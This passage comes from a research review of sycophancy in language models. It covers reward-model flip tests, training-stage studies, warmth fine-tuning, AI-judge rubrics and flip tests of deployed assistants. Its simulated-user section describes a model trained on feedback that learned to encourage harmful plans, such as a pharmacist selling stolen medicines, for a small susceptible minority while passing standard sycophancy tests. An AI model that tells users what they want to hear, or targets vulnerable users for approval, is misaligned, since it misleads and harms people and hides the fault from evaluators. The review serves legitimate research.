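| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

This is nearly a flip test for reward models. On more than half of the questions, AllenAI's model gave its highest score to whichever answer the user had suggested, even though it had picked the right one when the user suggested nothing. An assistant trained on those scores would have an incentive to give two users different answers to the same factual question. The older DeBERTa model has the worst figure in the first column, but it favoured the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user supplied it. Any added text seems to make it less accurate, so its 63% probably reflects that more than deference to the user. Some of the other models' errors may have the same cause, because the test included only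 questions they had previously got right.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user and deleting it. The same technique worked reasonably well against biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce unwarranted agreement without also reducing warranted agreement or causing other problems. One would expect this if the models had learned something close to "agree with the user", with no separate rule for users who are right.

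### Optimising against the scores

The reward gap predicts whether selecting answers with a reward model will increase agreement with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues used the gap to split their prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. They then ran best-of-N on drafts from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second.

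Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, since the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers. It is still informative because a gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another's, which were written without instructions to agree or correct. A version of the second model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the second model itself across the whole set of prompts, even though correction had scored higher on most of them. A minority of prompts with large gaps could have outweighed a majority with small ones, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that this happened.

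Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects three years earlier. They measured whether the assistant gave kinder feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it, whether it gave a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and whether it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Selecting the best of up to 32 drafts with the Claude 2 reward model reduced the suggested wrong answers and the repeated poem mistakes. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the feedback bias and the poem mistakes increased. In another training run, with an older reward model, the feedback bias and the suggested wrong answers increased, while the poem mistakes showed no clear trend.

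With the same reward model, the assistant repeated users' mistakes about poems less often under one procedure and more often under another. The starting models and the training prompts differed, and either could explain the discrepancy. Biased feedback was the only one of the three behaviours that rose in both training runs. It is also the closest to mirroring, because the test compares what the assistant tells a user who likes an argument with what it tells one who dislikes it. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed to it.

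A reduction in sycophancy can still be much smaller than was possible. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant promised it, and had the Claude 2 reward model score the answers again. The answers it picked were consistently less sycophantic than before. The reward model therefore had enough information to favour honest answers more strongly than it did by default.

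The researchers also had the reward model choose among 4,096 drafts from the model they had told to deceive. The selected answers were more truthful than that model's usual output, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% still failed to refute the false belief. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often failed to pick a truthful draft when one was available. The few truthful drafts may have been poorly written, which would justify some of these choices.

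### A weak average with strong local effects

The regression showed a modest but reliable preference for agreement, and the audit found that much of that preference was justified. In the tests of reward models, correction usually scored higher than agreement. These results are compatible if the reward for agreement varies by type of conversation.

Suppose raters compare answers to prompts in which the user makes a false claim. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on a third of these prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, so the average is exactly 50% and would show no bias. Suppose a model that initially agrees with 30% of the claims is then trained on these preferences at an optimisation pressure of β = 5. By the formula in the previous section, it ends up agreeing with 76% of the claims in the first group and 14% in the second. Its overall rate rises only to 35%, but it will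 usually agree with the false claims of a user whose prompts mostly fall into the first group.

The same thing can happen between datasets. Developers who mix votes from Chatbot Arena with judgements from Community Alignment might get a reassuring average on moral questions, while the reward model learns to distinguish the two kinds of conversation and rewards validation in those that resemble Chatbot Arena's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking and rebalancing preference data within subsets defined by whether the claims are valid and how open the user is to criticism.

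Even a detailed audit of preference data can't establish what a model would learn from it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that they didn't train one. A reward model might learn to reward agreement with everyone or, if it has enough knowledge of the subject, only with users who are right. It could also learn to reward agreement with valid factual claims and extend this to bad business plans, which hardly appear in the data.

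To find out, researchers would have to train two models from the same starting point, one on the original choices and one on a version changed so that it no longer rewarded unwarranted agreement. If the first became more sycophantic than the second, the choices would be the cause. Testing for mirroring in particular would also require a flip test on both models.

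## Training experiments: when agreement with the user grows

Some experiments train a model and measure how its agreement with users changes, while others compare saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training. Together, they suggest that rewards for approval account for only part of this agreement. Models tend to agree with a user's claims before they are rewarded for it, and training them to imitate sample answers can strengthen this tendency. Rewards for approval can strengthen it too, and in one simulation they produced a model that gave harmful advice mainly to the users who would reward it.

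### Agreement before any feedback

Early evidence suggested that approval was not the only cause. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) tested models on subjects where people disagree, such as politics, philosophy and AI research. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models in that study agreed with a user's stated opinion before any RLHF, and RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Approval can't have caused the tendency, because nobody had rated the models' answers yet. Pretraining, the initial training on text, could have caused it, because a passage that states an opinion often continues in agreement with it.

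Later results conflicted on whether base models, which have had only pretraining, are sycophantic. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in Google's larger base models, and instruction tuning (training to follow requests) increased it further. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or none.

Yao and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by testing 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions come from five lineages, each with a base model and at least one descendant. For two lineages, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they could also test the intermediate training stages. These begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preference data without a separate reward model.

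They gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Then they measured two things:

lead = ln [ P(model's own answer) / P(suggested answer) ]

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A user's suggestion can change the model's answer only if it pushes the model toward the suggested answer by at least as much as the right answer originally led. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong one 20%, a lead of 1.1 when measured as the natural log of their ratio. A push of 2 is enough to change its answer. If later training raises the right answer to 95% and lowers the wrong one to 1%, the lead becomes 4.6, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The trained model looks less sycophantic, although the user's suggestion pushes it as much as before.

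In practice, the training that followed pretraining multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy rose by only a few points on most of the question sets. Counting changed answers can therefore make models seem more resistant after later training when they are only firmer, and a firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

Every base model became more likely to choose an option when somebody suggested it, but much of this effect came from the option being mentioned rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had at least half as much effect as a professor's statement that the answer was B. A test of agreement that doesn't control for mention would therefore exaggerate the user's influence.

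Base models already gave some speakers more weight than others. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether each had the same result in a base model and in the released model built from it. The results matched in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and question sets. Giving weight to a professor is sensible because an expert's opinion is evidence. It is harder to defend giving more weight to a user who insists, but on general-knowledge questions, "I insist the answer is B" moved models more than the professor's plain statement. A professor who insisted moved them less than one who simply stated the answer.

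Later training often enlarged these effects. In the base models, the user's opinion shifted the answer by about one unit of log-odds more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the extra shift was between two and four units, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. It stayed roughly the same in the Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3, so later training doesn't always make a model defer more to a user's claim.

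### Giving way when the user objects

The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had got right into fifths by how firmly it held the answer. Base models mostly kept their answers and almost never abandoned those in the firmest fifth. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% of those in the firmest.

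The effect was stronger when the objection named an alternative. Models with later training followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their own correct answer. Holding an answer firmly did little to stop most of them from abandoning it. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each stage after pretraining, but Qwen2.5's released version gave up only about a quarter of its own, so conversational training doesn't have to produce this weakness either.

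If human approval were the main cause, agreement with the user should appear or grow mainly when training uses preference data. In Tülu 3, it was strongest straight after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation reduced it. In OLMo 2, it was also present after supervised fine-tuning but grew at each later stage. Other studies that Yao and colleagues discuss differ on the timing. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that giving way to the user grows mainly at the preference stage, while Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that some small base models already abandon about half their answers when challenged.

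The Tülu 3 result is good evidence that imitation alone can teach a model to back down, but it doesn't completely rule out a role for approval. The sample answers that a model imitates may come from other assistants, which may have learned to apologise and give way because raters liked it. Yao and colleagues also didn't vary what went into any training stage, so they can show when the behaviour appeared but not which examples caused it.

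The questions had correct answers, and the models replied with a single letter without reasoning first. The results are therefore better evidence about giving way on facts than about adapting to a user's politics or self-image. They may also explain why researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy, since agreeing with a claim in the prompt and dropping an answer under pressure seem to start at different stages of training.

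### Learning a warmer tone

Training a model to imitate examples can also change how much it agrees with users, even when the examples are meant to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from public conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without anyone rating the models' answers during training.

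The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, sometimes adding a remark about the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user believed. Depending on the test, the original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong. The warm models did worse:

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
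|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 11-point rise in errors when users expressed wrong beliefs overstates the increase in sycophancy. Warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points seem to come from extra deference to the user's belief. The result for sadness is closer to mirroring in one respect, because accuracy depended on the person asking. But sad users got more wrong answers in general, which isn't the same as getting answers that match their outlook.

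Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Training hadn't generally made the models less capable or less safe. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

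In the most useful control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so further training alone doesn't explain the damage. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than tone. The researchers checked only a sample of 50 rewritten messages by hand, so some of the warm replies may also have softened the content. Instructing the original models to be warm, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

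Optimising for approval could therefore increase agreement indirectly, by rewarding a friendly manner that leads to more agreement. Whether it does depends on how approval is measured. Optimising for heart reactions made Meta's assistant more cheerful, but *HumT DumT* found that the answers people preferred in comparisons were on average less warm. It is also unclear why warmth leads to errors. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model could learn that link from human writing. But all five models had already been through later training when the experiment began, so they could also have learned it from raters who rewarded both warmth and softening the truth.

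### Rewards from an AI judge

AI judges let researchers change the reward while keeping everything else fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-tuned model. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model scored them from 1 to 5 using a rubric. Training favoured the responses that scored above the average for that prompt. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the training didn't use the human choices in those datasets.

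The researchers started with about 3,600 names of values and groups of values and had a language model rate how likely each was to reward agreement. They tested 200 candidates on example conversations and chose 20, including empathy, courtesy and mentorship. For each, they trained two models, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The supportiveness rubric, which rewarded validating the user's views, also favoured responses that "avoid expressing doubt". The opposing rubric favoured honest criticism and challenges to the user when warranted.

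After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposing rubrics. The emphasised rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. If each comparison had been a coin toss, that would happen about once in a million tries, so the rubrics almost certainly had an effect. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points.

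The average gap of 2.95 points is small considering how different the rubrics were. It also overstates the effect of adding a value like supportiveness to a neutral rubric, because the opposing rubrics discouraged agreement. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, only 2 points less than the average for the emphasised rubrics. Even the "user compliance" rubric, under which the judge was supposed to penalise any pushback, had a gap of just 3.7 points. But the average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and was still widening when training stopped, so a longer run could have produced a much larger one.

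The researchers had deliberately chosen risky values, so they repeated the experiment with 20 random ones. This time, emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" reduced inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "self-expression" or "context-awareness" increased it. AI judges therefore don't push models towards agreement under every rubric.

The rubric for context-awareness is the most relevant to mirroring. It instructed the judge to favour responses whose tone, framing and content "align with the user's evident worldview". A language model wrote this to describe sensitivity to context, and nobody had chosen context-awareness because of its risk. A developer thinking of tone and reading level could easily approve the rubric. But the experiment measured agreement on a fixed set of prompts, without reversing the user's views, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would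 give opposite answers to people with opposite worldviews.

This experiment isolates its cause better than the other training experiments because the models in each pair had the same starting point, prompts and training method and differed only in the rubric. However, that cause is the wording of instructions to an AI judge. A human rater who likes supportive answers might still mark one down for endorsing a bad plan, whereas the AI judge was instructed to reward the endorsement.

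### Simulated users with different weaknesses

Users want different things, so their approval differs from that of a judge applying one rubric. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, come closest to testing whether training on user approval makes an assistant treat users differently. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In most of the experiments, the same kind of model played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

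In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made responses like those in the first group more likely and responses like those in the second less likely. The new model was then used in conversations with more users, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

One set of users (liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right) asked political questions that revealed their views without always stating them. The assistant agreed with them a good deal before training for approval and more afterwards, including with extreme views. No fixed set of opinions could have pleased all four groups, so the assistant was mirroring its users, and the training increased this. The high starting level again suggests that earlier training had caused some of the mirroring.

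Other users asked a therapy chatbot for help with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In one example, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicines from work and sell them for gambling money. Williams and colleagues then made the population more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Only a minority rewarded encouragement, and their short profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

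Even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the population, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The majority's feedback didn't prevent this because those users rated only the answers to their own messages, and a model that can tell the groups apart gets the highest total reward by giving each group what it likes. The training method may also have magnified the minority's influence. If the susceptible users' conversations all rated in the top sixteenth, that 2% of conversations would supply about a third of the positive examples.

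The profiles made it almost explicit which users to target, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to give the harmful advice to users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.

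In another version, the model had no user profile and both groups opened with identical messages, so it had to infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. An assistant can therefore adapt in this way without a stored profile, although it mistakes one type of user for the other more often.

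The favourite-colour result also shows that the model needed only a cue that predicted which users would reward bad advice, and didn't need to understand why they did. Real cues could be a user's vocabulary, age or political views, which developers might not think to check. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as the original on two standard sycophancy tests, presumably because the test prompts didn't contain the cues.

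These results depend on simulated users. The researchers decided that the susceptible ones would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. It does show that if a recognisable minority gives such feedback, optimisation can produce a model that exploits it. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, at least when every user was susceptible.

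### Human approval on its own

Researchers have isolated real human approval less well than the other possible causes. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning on human preferences while others didn't, but they had no matching run without the reward for agreement. Yao and colleagues observed a preference-training stage in two model lineages, with opposite results, and didn't separate human judgements from AI ones. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose work Williams and colleagues cite as support, did use human evaluators and found that RLHF can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. That is evidence that models can exploit real people's mistakes, though it concerns persuasion more than agreement.

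The simulation's results also don't automatically apply to paid raters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that contractors share. When the user is also the judge, the model can learn much more about them from their messages. This, along with users' personal stake in the answer, is a reason to expect more mirroring from thumbs-up ratings than from contractors' comparisons.

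Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that the same reward adds fewer percentage points of agreement to a model that rarely agreed to begin with. The effect of optimising for approval therefore depends on what pretraining and imitation have already done, so even a perfect experiment couldn't establish a fixed share of agreement that approval causes.

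## Tests of finished models: does the answer change with the user?

In a single conversation, a model that agrees with everybody looks the same as one that has adapted to the person asking. Researchers can tell them apart in a finished model by keeping the question fixed and changing who seems to be asking it, or what that person thinks. Such tests find that models often agree with whoever is asking. Evidence that models adapt to the particular person is scarcer and comes mainly from experiments that give the model a profile or history of the user.

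### Both sides of the same quarrel

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models on personal advice, where users rarely state beliefs that can be checked. They used the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. They measured four ways a model can protect a user's face too much: validating the user's feelings, giving vague guidance, accepting a questionable account of the situation, and siding with the user in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on.

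The models validated users in 72% of their answers to about 3,000 requests for advice, compared with 22% for people answering such requests. The models were indirect in 84% of answers (people in 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (people in 60%). These gaps don't by themselves show mirroring, because a model that treated every user the same way could also produce them. The figures also depend on GPT-4o, which classified the answers. It agreed well with Cheng and colleagues' human readers, but Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found weaker agreement when they repeated the check on newer models. Among the answers on which their two readers agreed, the readers judged that 30% accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o judged that 52% did.

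The test of moral conflicts is a kind of flip test, and it needs no judge. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose posts where readers had cleared the writer, used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's point of view, and asked the models for a brief verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o, and most of the open models were above 55%. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

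A model can clear both parties without siding with the user. One that tossed a coin would do so in 25% of pairs, so the rates for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 aren't high in themselves. Interpreting them also requires knowing how often each model blamed both parties. The models couldn't answer that nobody was at fault, a verdict that the forum allows. The retelling can also change the facts. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes the outing as "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A sensible friend who heard only her version might clear her too.

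Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in the third person, hoping to reduce sycophancy. This also tests whether the models were siding with the user, since the person in the story was no longer the one asking. GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of pairs, and two Llama models did so about as often as before. The verdicts therefore seem to depend on whose point of view the story takes, regardless of who is asking. Emotional validation depended much more on the user. GPT-4o validated both parties in 69% of pairs written in the first person and 29% of those written in the third. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure fell from 57% to 4%.

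### The same model in an app

Most researchers test models through the programming interface that developers use, which adds little to the question. Consumer apps can add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the paired conflicts to four models both ways. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties:

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
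|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Klem and Peters put every conflict to each app three times, and 91% of the pairs got the same classification each time, so the verdicts were not random. For three of the four models, ordinary users got noticeably more of this behaviour than you would expect from most published tests.

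The difference between interface and app doesn't have to come from training, because companies can also change an assistant's behaviour through its instructions. Klem and Peters suspect that the apps contain instructions to be warm and supportive, but their experiment can't confirm this. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern, because its app cleared both parties only about half as often as its programming interface. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may favour consistent judgements, but this doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model was so inconsistent outside the app.

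Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in training by scoring the answers in preference data. Across three datasets with a total of 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones validated the user. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred answers were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be indirect, but no more likely to accept the user's framing.

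The 5-point difference in the preference data, though small, could help explain why models validate users 50 points more often than people do. If whether one answer in a pair validates the user is unrelated to whether the other does, rates of 38% and 33% mean that the validating answer wins about 55% of the comparisons in which only one validates. In the theoretical examples, optimisation could turn the same slight preference into a strong tendency. The preference data doesn't explain the models' readiness to accept a user's framing, because it didn't reward that.

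### Changing one sentence

The two versions of an ELEPHANT conflict differ throughout. Bhalla and Gligorić's SWAY score comes from a cleaner flip test, in which only the sentence stating an opinion changes. They took 500 prompts from each of three sources: Reddit conflicts, pairs of answers to compare, and debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. To each prompt they added a nudge in one direction or the other, for instance that something is certainly true or certainly not true. The nudges varied in how certain they sounded and were phrased as statements, questions or instructions. Both directions mention the same claim, which guards against the effect Yao and colleagues found in base models, where merely mentioning a claim influenced the answer.

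On the Reddit conflicts, all six models shifted towards the nudge, with average scores from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. The score is a logarithm, so Mistral was typically about 3.3 times as likely to blame the writer when nudged to do so as when nudged to clear them, compared with about 1.3 times for Sonnet. More certain wording generally had a larger effect, especially in instructions such as "Consider that it's certainly A". A model might reasonably take that as a request to assume A, so part of the effect could come from following instructions.

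Some of the highest scores need careful interpretation. Mistral averaged 1.35 when comparing answers, partly because it scored 5.97 for one kind of nudge. That score means it chose A about 93% of the time when nudged towards A and never when nudged away from it. The reversal was real and nearly complete, but the ratio would be infinite without the tiny constant in the formula, so the score depends mostly on the size of that constant.

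On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shifted away from the user's opinion. When the user sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, so it was less than half as likely to answer yes to someone certain of yes as to someone certain of no. This over-correction makes the answer depend on the user's opinion, just as mirroring does.

Half of the nudges on Reddit posts condemn the writer, so they come close to testing whether a model will confirm a user's poor self-image instead of flattering them. However, the nudges refer to the writer as "OP" (original poster), as though somebody else were commenting. The score also compares the two nudges only with each other, so the favourable ones could have caused the whole shift. A version in which users condemn themselves, with a neutral prompt for comparison, would test whether assistants agree with people who think badly of themselves.

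### Telling the model who is asking

A SWAY nudge reveals only the user's opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied what the model knew about the person while keeping the message the same. They invented 953 users and wrote 3,298 messages to suit them, with each message making a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. They sent these to 14 models with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user, and sometimes put a conversation of 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) between the profile and the message. In one control, the profile described a different person.

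| What came before the user's message | Change in unwarranted agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile | close to 0 |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Without any of this context, the models gave unwarranted agreement to roughly 22% of messages, so a matching profile increased that rate by about a third. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The mismatched profile made little difference, so a personal description is not enough by itself to make a model more agreeable. This is the clearest evidence that a model's agreement can depend on who the user is.

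It still doesn't show that the model mirrors its users, because no user with the opposite outlook sent the opposite message. A profile that fits the message can also make its claim more believable. If the message is about hospital routines and the profile describes a nurse, the model may be giving too much weight to her supposed expertise, which is a different fault from reflecting her outlook.

Personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from someone else, so that effect can't depend on the model having information about the user's views. Similarly, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that prompts that sounded like a chat between friends drew far more agreement than neutral ones. An assistant with memory of its users might become more agreeable both because it has information about them and because its conversations with them are more personal.

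### Real users and their histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues used real chat histories instead of invented ones. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages on average. They then gave five models ten scenarios in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer, and counted the answers that didn't suggest the writer was at fault in any way.

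A memory profile summarising a student's conversations raised this rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30% without context), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 (36%) and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini (73%). Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the full conversations but didn't change detectably with the profiles, and GPT-5.1's didn't change detectably with either.

These increases are much larger than those from the invented profiles, but they may have less to do with the individual user. The students rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and higher ratings didn't predict more agreement. Filler conversations with no personal information raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information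 about the user.

Their political test is more interesting for mirroring because the users expressed no opinion in the question. Perez and colleagues had already tested models with invented biographies of users, but here the model had to infer a real person's politics from two weeks of mostly unrelated requests. It then had to explain a policy that the US government could adopt on one of ten topics, such as abortion or immigration. Each student compared an answer written with their history to one written without it, and used a four-point scale to rate how closely each matched their political views.

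Having the history made no detectable difference on average. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its answers matched the student's views more closely than when it had made no guess. The difference was about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The same students judged both the guess about their politics and the answers, and generous raters would tend to score both highly. People with easily guessed politics may also find a model's ordinary answers closer to their views. The regression Jain and colleagues describe doesn't account for either possibility, because it doesn't separately estimate how these students rated the answers written without their history. The political slant is plausible, but the finding needs repeating because it comes from only 38 people and two models.

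### Following the claim instead of the user

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that researchers have put too much emphasis on the user. A useful model has to revise its answers when a document, a search result or a person supplies new information. On their account, a model gives in to a mistaken user because it treats the user's statement as information and gives that statement too much weight.

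One study took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) had answered correctly, then added a statement endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of being right. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they changed answers only to please the user.

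In another test, the model was told in its prompt either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The mistaken user influenced the answer by about the same amount in both cases. This is good evidence that the model doesn't calculate, in each conversation, whether agreeing will win approval. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a habit that earned approval during training could persist even when the user won't see the answer. In both cases the model was also told that its score depended only on accuracy, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

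This explanation accounts well for models that give way on facts, and for the SWAY results, if a bare opinion counts as weak evidence. It also makes sense of the third-person conflicts, where the models seem to have accepted whichever account they were given. It doesn't explain why emotional validation dropped so much when the story was no longer about the user, and it doesn't easily explain a political slant when nobody has made a claim. The matching profiles are harder to classify because they contained no argument for the user's claim, but a model might have treated them as evidence that the user knew the subject.

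If agreeing with users and learning from evidence are closely linked, reducing one may damage the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured both on a mixture of questions. In half of them, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus was also less responsive to credible sources, following them 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructing models to resist the user's influence reduced both kinds of updating. In open models, deleting a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

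The trade-off may not be inevitable. Bhalla and Gligorić had models work out what they would answer if the user had leaned the other way before deciding. This brought SWAY scores close to zero for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt contained evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

### Giving way when unsure

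A model may also accept a user's suggestion because it wasn't sure of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. They summarised the spread of answers as

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

where p is the share of answers that went to each option. H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 2 if it divides its answers evenly among four options. They then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong, and recorded whether it switched. The averages across the seven models were:

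| Questions | Switched when H was 0 | Switched when H was above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% |
| Business | 16% | 30% |

Uncertainty clearly affects switching, in some models a great deal. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it was certain about and 77% of those it wasn't. But uncertainty leaves much of the switching unexplained. GPT-5.4 switched four times as often on economics questions it was uncertain about, but these were only a tenth or so of the total, so about 70% of its switches were on questions it had answered the same way every time.

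Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy", which goes too far. Their standard prompt asked the model to consider another option but didn't say that the user believed it, so the model had no opinion to defer to. Models generally switched more when the wording expressed a belief or attributed the option to an expert. A model can also repeat an answer a hundred times without good grounds for it. In the training experiments, later training made models much firmer but only slightly more accurate.

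The same model may therefore keep its answer on a well-known fact but agree with both managers about remote work, as the theory predicts. But uncertainty makes a model easier to move in any direction, so it can't alone explain why a matching profile increases agreement when the message stays the same, or why an answer would lean towards a user's politics when the question contains no suggestion.

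### Newer models

Companies also test their own models for sycophancy before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report on its capabilities and risks, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, whose name suggests the opposite fault. Sonnet 5 also adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. The two findings are compatible, because a model can flatter less than its predecessor and still defer to people about facts, and because half of those suggestions were correct.

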